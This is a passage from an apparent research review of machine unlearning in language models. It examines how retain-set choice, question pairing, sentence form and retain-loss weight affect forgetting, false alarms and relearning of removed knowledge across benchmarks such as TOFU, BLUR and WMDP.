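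The sets also differ in size, which changes how much the model trains on forgetting. The procedure cycles through the 98 forget questions until it has used every retain question once, so each forget question appears about seven times per pass with the direct set and fifteen times with the indirect one. The NPO model forgot less with the indirect set, despite training on each forget question about twice as often. Its score on harmless questions rose from 0.69 to 0.78, so closer protection may have reduced forgetting for this method. The DPO model did better on both scores with the indirect set, but the extra training could explain its gain in forgetting.

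Part of the harmless test also favours the indirect set, because it includes questions about other people in the same professions. The forgetting score covers only the 98 training questions, so a narrow gate could score well and still miss every reworded question.

### How to pair the examples

Bushipaka and colleagues then kept the full pool of retain questions and changed how training draws from it. A common scheme, which TOFU popularised, uses one retain question for each forget question in every pass. With this scheme all three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.37 on forgetting, barely above the original model. Cycling through the whole pool raised the scores to between 0.63 and 0.97.

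Most of that gap comes from the amount of training. Four passes of the one-to-one scheme use 392 pairs, while four passes through the whole pool use 7,204. The one-to-one scheme works, but slowly. After 100 passes, or 9,800 pairs, DPO reached 0.79 on forgetting and 0.78 on harmless questions, close to the best DPO result in the study.

A fairer comparison keeps the questions and the number of pairs the same and changes only which questions are paired. The researchers' own scheme pairs each forget question with retain questions connected with the same person, and pairs general questions at random. Compared with plain cycling, this raised DPO's forgetting score from 0.70 to 0.82 and left its score on harmless questions almost unchanged. NPO gained 0.02 on forgetting and 0.01 on harmless questions, while GradDiff lost 0.08 on forgetting and gained 0.05 on harmless questions. Peleg and colleagues,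 who paired questions by form, also found that the benefits varied between methods.

### Sentence form as a trigger

Forget examples often share a sentence pattern as well as a topic, so a gate could detect either. Many TOFU questions ask for the full name of an author born in a certain place on a certain date, and the answers begin "The full name of the fictitious author born in". *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) separated the words of these answers into the repeated pattern and the name. During unlearning, the probability of the pattern fell faster than the probability of the name, so much of the training's effect fell on the phrasing around the name it was supposed to hide.

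In both the hidden states and the gradients of the unlearned models, questions asking for other authors' full names were closer to the forgotten questions than were differently phrased questions about the forgotten authors. A retain set of other facts about those authors would therefore not cover the strongest shared feature, the phrasing of the question.

Yoon and colleagues next reworded the forget questions so they no longer followed one pattern. Unlearning then affected the name and the phrasing about equally. On questions about retained authors, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones rose from 0.10 to 0.41. Unlearning with the varied questions also took fewer training steps, so part of this gain may come from less general damage to the model.

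Earlier results from the BLUR benchmark suggested instead that topic was the main trigger. Its researchers retrained unlearned models on text that was closely related, loosely related or unrelated to the forgotten topic, and found that closer text restored more of the forgotten knowledge. If retraining on a certain kind of text lifts a block, the block probably relied on features of that text. But the three sets differed in size, so the models took different numbers of training steps. When Yoon and colleagues used the same number of steps for each set and compared the best results, most of the difference disappeared. In the Harry Potter tests, even mock-Latin filler text restored about as much as text about the characters. This is evidence against topic as the main trigger, but the filler text also lacks the sentence form of a quiz question, so neither topic nor sentence form can explain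 all of the recovery.

### Twenty-five examples instead of 500

If the retain set mainly determines which inputs the gate leaves alone, a few well-chosen examples might be enough. Ling and colleagues tested the effect of the number of examples by training RA² on Zephyr with 500 WikiText examples and with smaller subsets of them. They kept the total number of presentations the same, so each of the 25 examples in the smallest subset appeared twenty times as often as with the full set.

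| Retain examples | Ordinary MMLU (%) | With a forget term (%) | After a WMDP question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.56 | 56.67 | 41.77 |
| 250 | 52.85 | 53.21 | 44.19 |
| 100 | 55.90 | 58.28 | 52.04 |
| 50 | 54.90 | 57.41 | 50.11 |
| 25 | 56.03 | 58.11 | 51.82 |

Ordinary MMLU accuracy was only half a point lower with 25 retain examples than with 500. It was lowest with 250 examples, three points below the result for 100 examples that were part of the same set. Ten runs with the full set had a standard deviation of 0.06 points, so the drop is hard to attribute to random variation between runs. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than their number.

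Models trained with smaller retain sets may have scored higher after a WMDP question only because they had unlearned less. The comparison doesn't include WMDP accuracy, which would show whether they did. When Ling and colleagues reduced the forget loss by a third in another experiment, accuracy on these mixed prompts rose from 44.6% to 53.9%, but average WMDP accuracy also went back up from 30.6% to 49.7%. RA² also takes its anchors from the retain examples, so changing those examples changes where the method sends forget text as well as what it protects.

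The weight of the retain loss can matter even when the retain examples stay the same. When Ling and colleagues raised the weight from 80 to 260, accuracy on questions that followed a WMDP question rose from 29.3% to 43.0%. Ordinary MMLU accuracy rose by only 1.3 points, while WMDP accuracy rose by two points in biology and fell by less than one in cybersecurity. Distant text can therefore reduce false alarms near the topic if the retain loss has enough weight.

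Together with the results of Choi and colleagues, this suggests that the kind of retain example matters more than the number. Twenty-five pieces of general text preserved general knowledge nearly as well as 500 did. In the other experiment, 50,000 general instructions protected a target's neighbours much less than a retain set that included them. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and nobody seems to have varied both the kind and the number of examples in one experiment. General knowledge is also the easiest thing for general text to protect, so we can't infer from the experiment with 25 examples how many close neighbours a retain set would need.

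### False alarms against misses

The calculation with Varchi predicts a trade-off. Using close neighbours of the forget set as retain examples makes the gate put less weight on the features the two share, which reduces false alarms but also makes the gate miss more questions that don't name the target. The studies give this prediction some support, but they hardly test whether the gate misses more of these questions.

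In the BLUR results from Ling and colleagues, adding a KL retain loss to gradient ascent raised the share of the original model's answers that survived on retain questions from 0.23 to 0.29, but also raised it on forget questions from 0.12 to 0.16. When a prompt combined both kinds of question, the surviving share of the retain answer rose from 0.06 to 0.08. With NPO, the retain loss made little difference to questions asked separately and lowered the score on combined ones from 0.06 to 0.03. So a retain loss can help with retain questions asked alone without helping much when the forget topic appears beside them.

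Choi et al., Tian et al. and Bushipaka et al. all measured forgetting and retention, while the experiment with 25 examples measured only retention. But a forgetting score on familiar questions can't detect the questions that a narrower gate would miss. NPO's results with direct and indirect neighbours look like a trade-off between the two scores, but they don't show which questions got past the gate.

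Peleg and colleagues came closest to a full test when they removed groups of retain questions from JensUn++'s training, because their test included indirect questions. Forgetting stayed complete in those runs, so close retain examples don't always cause misses. But indirect questions recovered no facts after coarse training with JensUn++ either, so the retain set had little room to make a difference. Testing RMU and NPO would be more sensitive, because indirect questions did recover facts after unlearning with those methods.
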